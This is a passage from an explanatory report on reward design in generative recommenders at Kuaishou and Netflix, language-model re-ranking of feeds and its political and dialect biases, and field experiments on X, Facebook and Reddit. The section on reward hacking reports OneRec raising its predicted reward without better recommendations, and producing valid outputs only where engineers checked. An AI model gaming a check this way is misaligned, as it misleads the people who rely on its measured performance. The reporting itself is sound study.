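| Farm video | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| Video B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| Video C | 0.50 | −0.37 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Video D | 0.20 | −1.46 | 0.20 | −1.35 |

Training had been making the farm video more likely, but now makes it slightly less likely. It also starts to make video C more likely, even though C's own reward has not changed.

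The farm video's advantage turns negative only if the factor is below about 0.56, because its reward must fall below 0.5, the average of the other three videos. With a factor of 0.8, its advantage would be 0.71, so training would still promote it, but less strongly. The penalty would also have no effect for a user whose candidates all came from content farms, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor scales the mean and standard deviation equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. A group of 512 candidates is unlikely to contain only farm videos, but the penalty does get weaker as their share of the group grows.

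In Kuaishou's test, exposure to content-farm videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. If the 9.59% is a relative change and content farms had supplied 20% of the videos shown, their share would have fallen to about 18%.

Kuaishou reduced unwanted content by changing a model's weights, but the *OneRec Technical Report* describes this in about half a page. It omits the target share, the factor, the number of users, the length of the test and any margin of error. It also doesn't explain how Kuaishou identifies a content farm, so outsiders can't tell how often the penalty affects creators who carefully edit other people's videos. Watch time described as "stable" could still have fallen slightly.

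The penalty reflected Kuaishou's own preferences. The P-Score favoured farm videos because users engaged with them, but the company decided that the feed contained too many. It said that they "may negatively impact the platform's ecosystem". That may well be right, since creators have less reason to make original videos if copies do better. But no rater judged the videos harmful, and the report does not show that users complained less or felt more satisfied afterwards.

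The engineers also say that traditional recommenders don't allow such precise control. They did not compare the penalty with ordinary demotion, which Facebook and TikTok have used to reduce unwanted posts without reinforcement learning. Changing the model has one clear advantage over demotion, because a recommender that generates fewer farm videos leaves more room among its candidates for other videos.

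### Higher rewards without better recommendations

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), recommenders that generate items are prone to it because their reward usually comes from a ranking model trained on past recommendations, and that model's scores are unreliable for items unlike those in its training data.

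Kuaishou's engineers saw signs of the problem when they trained OneRec using the predicted view-through rate as the reward. This reward is simpler than the P-Score and closely tied to watch time. The table compares the results with those of Kuaishou's older recommender.

| Videos generated per request | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
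| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 128 videos per request, people watched for 5.22% longer under reinforcement learning but viewed 15.06% fewer videos, so they spent about 24% more time on each one. They may have found better videos, or the model may have picked longer ones. The engineers accepted that a rise in watch time did not prove that the recommendations were good. Views also fell without reinforcement learning. It accounted for more than half of the fall with 32 videos per request, added a little to the fall with 128, and slightly reduced it with 512.

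The engineers identified "slight reward hacking" in a different comparison. They trained OneRec on videos generated by either its original version or its current version. Using the current version's videos raised the predicted reward by 5.61%, but time in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56% above the older recommender. They blamed a poorly defined reward. With the P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed, each by less than 1%.

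Another problem was that, after reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the video codes OneRec generated matched a real video. When training made one code less likely, most of the probability it lost moved to the code that was already most likely. The codes of many real videos became almost as unlikely as codes that belong to no video.

The engineers added a second reward for valid codes. At first they checked only the five most probable of every 128 codes. Those five soon became valid, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. The model had apparently learned to produce valid codes only where the engineers checked. When they checked five random codes instead, the overall share of valid codes rose to 95%.

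Penalizing unwanted content means lowering its probability, and this kind of training is least stable when it lowers probabilities. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary GRPO limits the updates that promote an item but not those that suppress one. If an item has become much more likely since the model generated it, the update against it can be arbitrarily large, and a few such items can dominate training. OneRec already used a modified version of GRPO that limits these updates.

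Even a stable method is limited by the quality of its reward model. Xu, Yao and Zou (2026) studied this limit at the online retailer JD.com in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. JD.com's ranking models, which serve as the reward models, learn from logs of items that customers were shown, so they have little information about other items. Rewards helped most when the recommender was uncertain and the ranking model could distinguish the item the customer chose from the generated alternatives. In other cases they made little difference or did harm. Xu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to trust a reward matters more than designing a stronger one.

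OneRec's gains in live tests also depended heavily on re-ranking. On the main Kuaishou app, the trained model alone changed time in the app by only 0.01% and reduced likes by 2%. When Kuaishou also used the reward model to choose among the generated videos, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. Some of that gain came from serving fresh recommendations at busy times, when the older system had reused stored ones. Compared with a version of the older system that never reused them, OneRec increased time in the app by 0.20%.

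### Rewards taken directly from users' behaviour

Kuaishou's next version relied less on predicted rewards. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons: generating and scoring extra videos took so much computing power that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users, and the model could exploit the reward model's errors. OneRec-V2 can learn from what people did with the videos they were shown.

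Raw watch time would favour long videos, so Kuaishou compares each view with the same person's earlier views of videos of similar length. Suppose someone watches a 30-second video for 25 seconds, and they watched 18 of 20 earlier videos of about that length for 25 seconds or less. The view scores 18/20, or 0.9. Videos the user marked "dislike" get an advantage of −1. Other videos get +1 if their scores are in the top quarter of the training batch, and Kuaishou ignores the rest during training.

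A "dislike" is rare but directly shows what a user doesn't want, while the positive signal is still watch time. Because the formula uses real watch time, the model can't increase its reward through wrong predictions, but people may still watch things for longer than they would like. The formula also has no term for content farms, so a farm video that holds someone's attention unusually well receives the full +1.

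To make learning from dislikes safe, OneRec-V2 uses a new training method called gradient-bounded policy optimization. The less likely the model is to recommend a disliked video, the more gently the method pushes against it. At a probability of 0.5, it pushes as hard as the old method, but at 0.001 its push is about a thousandth as strong. Zheng and colleagues later tested the method on public datasets and found that training was more stable than with rival methods and accuracy was competitive.

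Kuaishou compared both kinds of reward in live tests. On the main app, the direct signals raised time in the app by 0.299% over the first OneRec, and the reward model by 0.269%. But comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and only 0.9% with the direct signals. Each trained model improved most on what its reward measured. Kuaishou used only the direct signals in the version it deployed, partly to keep the system simple.

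Another test showed a popularity bias. When OneRec-V2 handled all requests from a group of users, views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite, a smaller version of the app. Likes, comments and shares rose by 10% or more. A new creator could easily lose an audience under this system, and the engagement figures would not show it. Kuaishou's engineers called the trend concerning and left it for future work.

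Kuaishou's push notification system gives complaints more weight. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a points system in which a proper view earns 2 points and a like 1, while a dislike costs 5 and a report 10. The system then converts the points into advantages with the same formula as OneRec, which removes much of the difference between a dislike and a report. If a user watches four videos that earn 3, 2, 2 and −10 points, the reported video has an advantage of −1.73. If the user had only disliked it, for −5 points, its advantage would have been −1.72. The report lowers the advantage barely more than a dislike would because the lower score also increases the standard deviation, which the formula divides by. The difference is larger in longer sessions, but still smaller than the points suggest.

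In live tests, adding these rewards increased shares by 7.57% and likes by 0.75%. Liang and colleagues do not say whether dislikes or user reports fell, although the penalties target them directly.

Kuaishou has not settled on one approach to rewards. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou shopping recommender that still uses a ranking model as its reward. *OneBar* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches to Kuaishou's viewers. This system avoids a separate reward model because such a model is tied to the logs it was trained on.

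### Netflix's simpler use of rewards

Netflix has tried both full reinforcement learning and a less resource-intensive alternative. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate a member's whole homepage, using a second model to predict the page's reward. To limit reward hacking, they kept the KL penalty that Kuaishou had dropped, so the pages stayed similar to those the reward model had been trained on. The predicted reward rose steadily, but Wang and colleagues call this evaluation "largely circular" because the same reward model supplied both the training target and the test. Outside raters couldn't replace it, since they don't know what a particular member likes. Netflix had not yet tested this version on members.

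The alternative is a reward-weighted loss. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, use it to train a ranker based on a large language model. The ranker learns to predict which titles members chose, and reward models decide how much each choice counts:

loss = reward weight × −log(predicted probability of the chosen title)

Suppose the ranker gave a 10% probability to each of two chosen titles. Without weights, each would add 2.30 to the loss. If the first choice has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5, they add 4.61 and 1.15, so training adjusts the ranker much more toward predicting choices like the first.

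Netflix gives more weight to viewing that tends to bring members back or lead them to explore more of the catalogue. Other weights adjust the balance between films, games and live events, and between new and old titles. These weights reflect the company's business goals and its estimates of long-term satisfaction, both derived from behaviour.

Because the ranker learns only from titles that members chose, it can't invent candidates that exploit the reward model's errors. The method is also weaker than OneRec's, because a low weight only reduces a choice's influence on training, whereas a negative advantage makes a video less likely to be recommended. In early experiments, GRPO brought further gains over ordinary fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues postponed it because of the cost of training.

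In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's unnamed core metric by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at Netflix's scale. The test compared the whole new ranker with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the reward weights contributed. It also didn't measure unwanted content.

Netflix enforces firm rules with a filter rather than with rewards. While GenPage builds a page, the software blocks every title that would break a rule, such as a drama in a row of comedies. According to Wang and colleagues, training signals can encourage a model to follow a rule but can't guarantee that it will. A platform that wanted to exclude content farms entirely would need a similar filter, because a lower reward only makes their videos less likely to appear.

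## Language models that re-rank feeds, and the biases they bring

Kuaishou had to collect questionnaire answers or retrain OneRec to change what its feeds favoured. A chatbot can re-rank a feed without either step because its developers have already tuned it on people's judgments of what is helpful or harmful. An engineer can describe the unwanted content in a prompt and have the model reorder the posts. The new order reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the prompt and, less visibly, those of the people whose writing and ratings shaped the model.

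### Sorting videos by pairwise comparison

Platforms' classifiers for harmful posts need new labels and more training whenever a new kind of harm appears, such as a dangerous challenge among teenagers. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general language model could judge harm without this training. They showed it two texts at a time and asked whether the first, the second or neither was more harmful.

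An item gains a point each time the model picks it as the more harmful of a pair, and the system sorts the list from the lowest score to the highest. The "neither" option keeps harmless items from gaining points when the model compares them with each other. The method needs a lot of computation. A list of 20 videos contains 190 pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of 380 questions. Ranking the 50 posts that X's ranker keeps per request would take 2,450 questions.

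They tried three prompts. In the zero-shot prompt, they only asked which text was more harmful. In another, they added a definition of harmful content that covered false information, hate and harassment, addictive content (such as gambling), clickbait, sexual content and physical danger. In the few-shot prompt, they gave examples of harmful content instead of a definition.

The main test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 12,500 YouTube videos that experts and crowdworkers had labelled as harmful or harmless. The researchers drew random lists of 20 videos, with 10% to 50% of each list harmful, and gave the model only text about each video. For comparison, they sorted the same lists by scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments, and from OpenAI's Moderation API.

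Oak and colleagues introduced two measures of exposure. PP*k* is the fraction of the list that a user gets through before reaching the *k*-th harmful item. If the first harmful video is in fifth place out of 20, PP1 is 0.25. The other measure, exponentially weighted normalization (EWN), gives the first place a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. It adds up the weights of the places that hold harmless items, and compares the total, S, with the totals for the worst and best possible orders:

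EWN = (S − S_worst) / (S_best − S_worst)

For a list of four items, two of them harmful, S is 1.5 in the best order and 0.375 in the worst. The order harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful has an S of 1.25 and an EWN of 0.78. Swapping the first two items lowers the EWN to 0.33 because the first position is weighted so heavily.

The table shows the average position of the first harmful video, calculated from the PP1 results. The last row shows where a perfect sort would put it.

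| | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random order | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Perspective API | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with definition | 11.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 11.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect sort | 19 | 15 | 11 |

The language model beat both tools at every level, but when 30% of the videos were harmful, a user would still meet the first harmful one in about fifth place. The prompt with a definition raised EWN by 0.079 at 10% harmful content and by 0.250 at 50%, and Oak and colleagues argue from this that their method becomes more useful as the share of harmful content rises. However, the original lists at 10% already scored 0.874 out of 1, which left little room to improve. The method closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score at 10% and only 49% at 50%.

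Much of the advantage over the two tools came from the range of harms in the YouTube data. Perspective rates toxicity, so it isn't designed to mark down clickbait or a fake cure. On a set of comments labelled only for toxicity, Perspective put the first harmful comment in 13th place on average, while GPT-3.5 put it no further down than ninth. Perspective may have had an unfair advantage there, because its developers released the data and may have trained it on them. All the methods sorted a hate speech dataset almost perfectly.

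The best prompt also depended on the model. Adding the definition helped GPT-3.5 but worsened the rankings of two smaller open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2. With the definition, Llama 2's ranking scored below the random order it started from. All three models are old, and newer ones would probably sort more accurately.

Oak and colleagues' method sorts videos by harm alone and ignores the order the platform chose. They tested it on lists drawn at random from a dataset, and nobody watched the re-ranked lists, so they could not measure whether the videos suited a user, how long people would watch or whether they would come back. They also have no result comparable to the fall in sessions that Facebook saw in its first "bad for the world" test. Other researchers have measured such effects in field experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit.

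### What models select from a hundred posts

Oak and colleagues checked only whether harmful videos moved down. A language model that reorders a feed may also favour some subjects or authors, even if nobody asked it to. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases by giving models 100 posts at a time and asking for the top ten.

The study tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit, using six prompts. One was neutral and read only "Rank these posts". The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, be popular, generate engagement, inform people, or provoke debate. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, platform and prompt, for a total of 5,400 rankings. The models received up to 200 characters of each post and no information about its author, its likes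 or the person who would read it.

The selected posts scored about 0.13 higher than the pool on a 0-to-1 measure of polarizing content. The debate prompt had the largest effect (+0.23), followed by the neutral prompt (+0.21) and the engagement prompt (+0.16). A prompt that states no objective can therefore still favor polarizing posts.

The polarization measure is questionable because it comes from a classifier built to sort tweets by topic, and the average scores of the three pools (0.45, 0.80 and 0.82) nearly match their shares of posts about news and social issues (45%, 78% and 82%). On Twitter, the debate prompt raised the polarization score by 0.41 and the share of news posts by 42 percentage points. Much of what Pagan and colleagues call polarization may therefore be a preference for news over posts about daily life. That preference would still change a feed considerably, since the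 neutral prompt raised the share of news on Twitter by 35 points, but it wouldn't necessarily make the feed more divisive.

The effect on toxicity depended almost entirely on the prompt. When asked for engaging posts, Claude chose posts that were more toxic by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini by 0.12, and GPT-4o Mini by 0.03. When asked for informative posts, all three chose less toxic ones. The models had no engagement data, so they must have learned in training that toxic posts attract reactions. An operator who asks a language model for engaging posts can bring back the toxic content that re-ranking was supposed to reduce.

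The clearest skew by type of author was political. In the Twitter pool, right-leaning authors wrote 43% of the posts and left-leaning authors 18%, and most of the rest came from authors whose politics the researchers could not determine. On average, the models' selections raised the left's share by 9 points and lowered the right's by about 4. The right still had the larger share on those averages, at about 39% to 27%, although Pagan and colleagues write that the selections invert the pool's political composition. Gauthier and colleagues found a skew in the opposite direction in X's own ranker.

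Changing the prompt usually altered this skew without removing it. Left-leaning authors gained 17 points under the debate prompt and 14 under the neutral one. Asking for popular posts almost eliminated their gain, and asking for engagement gave right-leaning authors slightly more than their share of the pool. Right-leaning authors lost 12 points under the prompt for informative posts and 11 under the prompt for a general audience.

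The models had no information about who wrote each post, so the skew must have come from the text. The debate and neutral prompts favoured both news and the left most strongly, so left-leaning authors in this sample may have posted more of what the models select. The engagement prompt doesn't fit that explanation, because it also favoured news but did not disadvantage the right.

These results are less secure than one might expect from the number of rankings. The author data cover only 279 accounts, which two small language models labelled from profiles and posts, so a few prolific accounts could produce much of the skew. Political leaning explained only about 1.3% of the variation in what the models selected, and the polarization score 5.5%. The evidence on other author groups is weaker still. Claude under-selected women's posts by about 4 points, while the other two models slightly over-selected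 them. The share of posts by authors from ethnic minorities barely changed, but the researchers could not determine minority status for almost half of the pool.

### Raters and dialects

The people who label training data are one source of bias. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The raters had contributed to this bias, because they called fewer of these tweets offensive when told the author's likely dialect.

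Raters' beliefs also affect how they label toxicity. In a later study by Sap's group, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring more raters from the same population would make the labels more consistent but not fairer. A feed that uses such labels to demote posts reduces the reach of Black users' ordinary conversation and may leave up some of the abuse aimed at them.

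Preference tuning can introduce a similar skew. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested picked the preferred answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model favoured a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

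Clumsy translation may explain part of the drop. All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, but on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, nine models scored the African American version higher and six scored the mainstream version higher. Mire and colleagues did not test feeds, so their results show how a skew could get into a chatbot but not how much it would affect the way the chatbot ranks posts.

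Replacing older classifiers with language models has not solved the problem. The problem is becoming more pressing because Perspective API's last day is 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*) and many platforms are moving to language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. Annotators from those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

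The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across all the posts, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, with almost every score below zero. WildGuard, a system designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

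Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems closer to the annotators' judgments, but moved Llama 3 and another general model further away. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved the most, but it also became more lenient toward derogatory posts, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid. The annotators answered as if the author belonged to the group, but a moderation system often can't know whether that's true. The models in this audit are also no longer current, so it doesn't show how well the newest ones would do. Results from Sabadin and colleagues suggest that greater capability may not help everyone equally. They tested how well five open systems could tell harmful posts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The more capable systems did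 better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served speakers grew.

### One model, two instructions

The prompt is the easiest of these influences to change. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect using YouTube viewing histories from a panel of American adults. Automated accounts replayed the videos in these histories, and GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 re-ranked the 30 sidebar recommendations that the accounts then received.

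One prompt instructed the model only to find the best match to the viewer's history. The other also instructed it to broaden the range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The main analysis covers only right-leaning histories, from 76 people, because the data contained few left-leaning ones.

The table shows the probability that a video of each kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of any other kind. A random order would give 0.50. The ranges cover the three models.

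| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personalization only | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |
| On the viewer's political side | 0.50 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.41–0.46 |
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Most similar to what the viewer watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.51–0.55 |

When prompted only to personalize a feed, with no mention of politics, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3.8 ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos higher. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was too small to distinguish from chance. Sol also refused 590 of 600 requests when the prompt explicitly asked for partisan matches. Its developers' safety training may therefore have restrained it under the ordinary prompt too, but outsiders can't check this. A platform that switched models could change its viewers' exposure to extreme videos without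 changing the prompt.

The added instructions made all three models rank such videos well below where YouTube had placed them. They also removed most of the relevance gained from personalization. Ghasemian and colleagues found no loss of relevance compared with YouTube's order, but they measured relevance by similarity of content, which YouTube does not appear to optimise for. In the 1.1% of cases where the video the viewer watched next was among the 30, YouTube had ranked it well above chance. The study therefore doesn't show that people would watch as much with the re-ranked order.

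The instructions also had less effect on political variety than their wording suggests. The top ten videos covered a wider range of views than with personalization alone, but not a measurably wider range than in YouTube's order.

GPT-4o Mini assigned the label "conspiratorial or extreme". In a check on 300 videos, human reviewers agreed with 62% of its flags. Two people who separately labelled the videos agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44). Some of the measured reduction in extreme content therefore probably came from demoting ordinary political videos.

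In another experiment, Ghasemian and colleagues made up viewing histories and had the models choose between videos on the same topic from the opposite political side and videos on other topics from the viewer's own side. After histories about abortion or immigration, the models mostly ranked videos on the same topic higher. After histories about elections, they tended to rank videos from the viewer's side higher, most strongly for right-wing histories. When all the candidate videos were on the same topic and the history was strongly partisan, every model ranked videos from the viewer's side higher. If a prompt asks only for relevance, how much a viewer's politics affects the ranking depends on the model.

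### What credibility costs in relevance

A designer can give a language model less control over the ranking by using it only to judge posts and leaving the reordering to a formula. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) applies this approach to misleading posts on X. The method needs only the order in which the posts arrive, so it could run in a browser extension without the platform's cooperation.

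Credibility here means the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would consider a post not misleading. The estimate combines X's Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, with other users' ratings of those notes and a verdict from GPT-4o, which sometimes draws on news articles. The model's verdict counts as much as ten user ratings, so it largely determines the estimate when a post has few ratings and barely affects it when there are hundreds.

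The formula assumes that readers continue from each post to the next with a fixed probability λ, so the chance of seeing the post in place *p* is λ to the power *p*. It then chooses the order that minimises:

α × (total number of places that posts move) − (expected credibility of the posts seen)

A high α keeps the feed close to the platform's order, and a low α gives priority to credibility. In an invented example, the platform ranks posts A, B and C in that order, their credibilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and λ is 0.8. The platform's scores for the posts, which the formula doesn't use, are 3, 2.9 and 1. The table weights both credibility and platform score by the chance that the reader sees each post.

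| Order | Places moved | Expected credibility | Expected platform score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1.043 | 4.768 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1.155 | 4.752 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 1.206 | 4.496 |

Swapping A and B raises credibility by about 11% and lowers the platform score by only 0.3%, because the platform had rated the two posts almost equally. Moving A to the bottom raises credibility by less than half as much as the swap did and lowers the platform score by another 5%. The formula makes the first change if α is below 0.056 and the second if α is below about 0.026. All three orders in the table are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other order improves one of the two goals without hurting the other.

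Bayiz and colleagues measured the trade-off between relevance and credibility on feeds of 50 posts from 2021 to 2024. They couldn't run X's ranker, so they ordered the posts by number of likes and used the logarithm of that number as the platform score. Their results were never more than 7% worse, on either goal, than the best trade-off possible with access to the scores. This loss is in addition to the relevance lost whenever a feed is re-ranked for credibility.

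Bayiz and colleagues tested only posts that had attracted Community Notes, and these are much more disputed than the posts in a typical feed. A real feed would probably contain fewer misleading posts to re-rank, and its ranker would respond to many signals besides likes.

For readers who see about five posts per visit, the gap to the best trade-off stayed below 4%. It was wider for readers who see about 20 posts, partly because the formula gives the same penalty for moving a post near the bottom of the feed as for moving one at the top, where many more people would notice.

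## Field experiments that re-ranked feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit

Bayiz and colleagues tested their formula on stored posts, so nobody read the re-ranked feeds. Other researchers have re-ranked people's feeds during ordinary use of X, Facebook and Reddit, then measured how long users stayed and how they felt about their political opponents. Most used a browser extension to rearrange posts before the user saw them. Human judgment entered the rankings through classifiers trained on people's labels, or through a language model and the researchers' prompt. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a platform's model.

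### Meta's election experiments

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known early experiments around the 2020 US election. In separate experiments, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, cut the number of reshared posts, showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, or removed political ads. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, lists several of the resulting papers, including one whose title describes like-minded sources on Facebook as "prevalent but not polarizing".

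The timing may have affected the comparison with a chronological feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranker after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and that the published analysis did not account for them. The ranked feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual. This most affects the finding on how much misinformation each feed contained, but a smaller difference between the feeds would also have been less likely to change attitudes.

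Long exposure to ranked feeds is another possible reason. As Nature Asia notes, Meta's experiments could not show whether the ranker had shaped people's views before the researchers switched it off. A later experiment by Gauthier and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible, because switching X's ranker on changed people's opinions but switching it off did not.

Meta's experiments also changed the feed in blunt ways. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the abuse from accounts the user follows, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources may contain more insults from the other side. Stray's team suggest that these blunt changes are the likeliest reason Meta's findings differed from theirs in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post about their own results.

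Targeting a kind of content doesn't guarantee an effect, however. An experiment published in July 2026 cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports no measurable change in belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization. Stray and colleagues believe most people see little misinformation to begin with, which could partly explain the result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the result was the same among those who had seen the most.

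### Hiding toxic posts and moving hostile ones

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from some participants, then compared their social media use with that of the other participants. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement. Earlier studies had found only that toxic posts get more reactions, which might have been due to their subjects or their authors. If toxicity itself draws people in, a platform that hides toxic posts should expect people to use it somewhat less.

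In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi and colleagues studied attitudes instead. They hypothesized that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing content, so a ranker that favours genuine political dialogue should polarize them less than one that favours demagoguery. For ten days they moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in participants' X feeds. Affective polarization shifted by about 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party's supporters from 0 to 100.

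The extension re-ranked the feeds in real time, without X's help. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, calls the study some of the clearest causal evidence so far that feed algorithms shape polarization. But the study ran for only ten days on one platform, and over a longer period people might get used to a calmer feed, or get bored and leave.

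### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues designed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to last longer and cover more platforms. By "prosocial" they mean intended to benefit others and improve relations between groups. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and expert judges helped choose three. The organisers added two of their own, with some funding from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective API.

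The extension ran in Chrome on desktop computers. When a participant opened one of the three sites, the extension fetched the top posts (50 on X and Reddit, and 45 in two batches on Facebook) and sent their text to the researchers' server. One of the five rankers then reordered, removed or added posts. Ads and items without text stayed in place. The server took half a second to return every feed, including the control group's unchanged feeds, so differences in speed could not explain the results. All participants first used their normal feeds for at least two weeks, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

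The simplest ranker, Uprank Bridging, sorts posts and comments by the average of six scores from Perspective API, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Jigsaw had trained the classifiers on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. The second ranker, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracts points for hostile qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

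Divisive rhetoric here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation, with the last three combined into one score. Toxicity includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. The table uses invented scores to show how each ranker treats two posts.

| | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Score from Uprank Bridging | Score from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
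|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-argued but furious complaint | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A friendly question | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Uprank Bridging ranks the complaint first because it does not penalize anger. Once the ranker subtracts points for hostility, the friendly question ranks above the complaint.

Neither formula includes the platform's own score. On average, each ranker moved a post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places out of 50. A random shuffle would move posts by about a third of the list, so the rankers can have kept little of the platform's order among those posts. The platform still decided which 50 posts the rankers received.

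The other three rankers added posts from outside the feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that might surprise a partisan, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat, or the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. GPT-4o picked them from several hundred accounts, pages and forums, and rejected posts it classified as frivolous, conspiratorial or written to provoke outrage. For some choices, the ranker used participants' answers to a survey on nine political issues to look for posts they would disagree with from sources they would usually agree with.

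Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues with other such posts that were predicted to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o Mini estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find each post, and a post needed a score of at least 3 for both. The team used tweets labelled in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues to train the classifier that identified political and social posts. They did not systematically check whether GPT-4o Mini's estimates matched the opinions of actual Republicans and Democrats.

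Add News inserted stories into the feed without removing anything. The stories came from 95 outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable, a quarter of them from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. Add News chose stories similar to posts each user had recently been served, and limited them to 15% of the feed.

None of the five rankers used participants' stated preferences about what they wanted to see. The new feeds instead reflected the preferences of the research teams, the people who had rated comments for Jigsaw, the two organisations that rate news outlets, and the developers of GPT-4o.

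### Slightly less polarization

The main analysis covers 9,386 American adults, observed between September 2024 and February 2025. Stray and colleagues had randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each ranker. Their index of affective polarization combines two measures, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they would be having friends from their own party.

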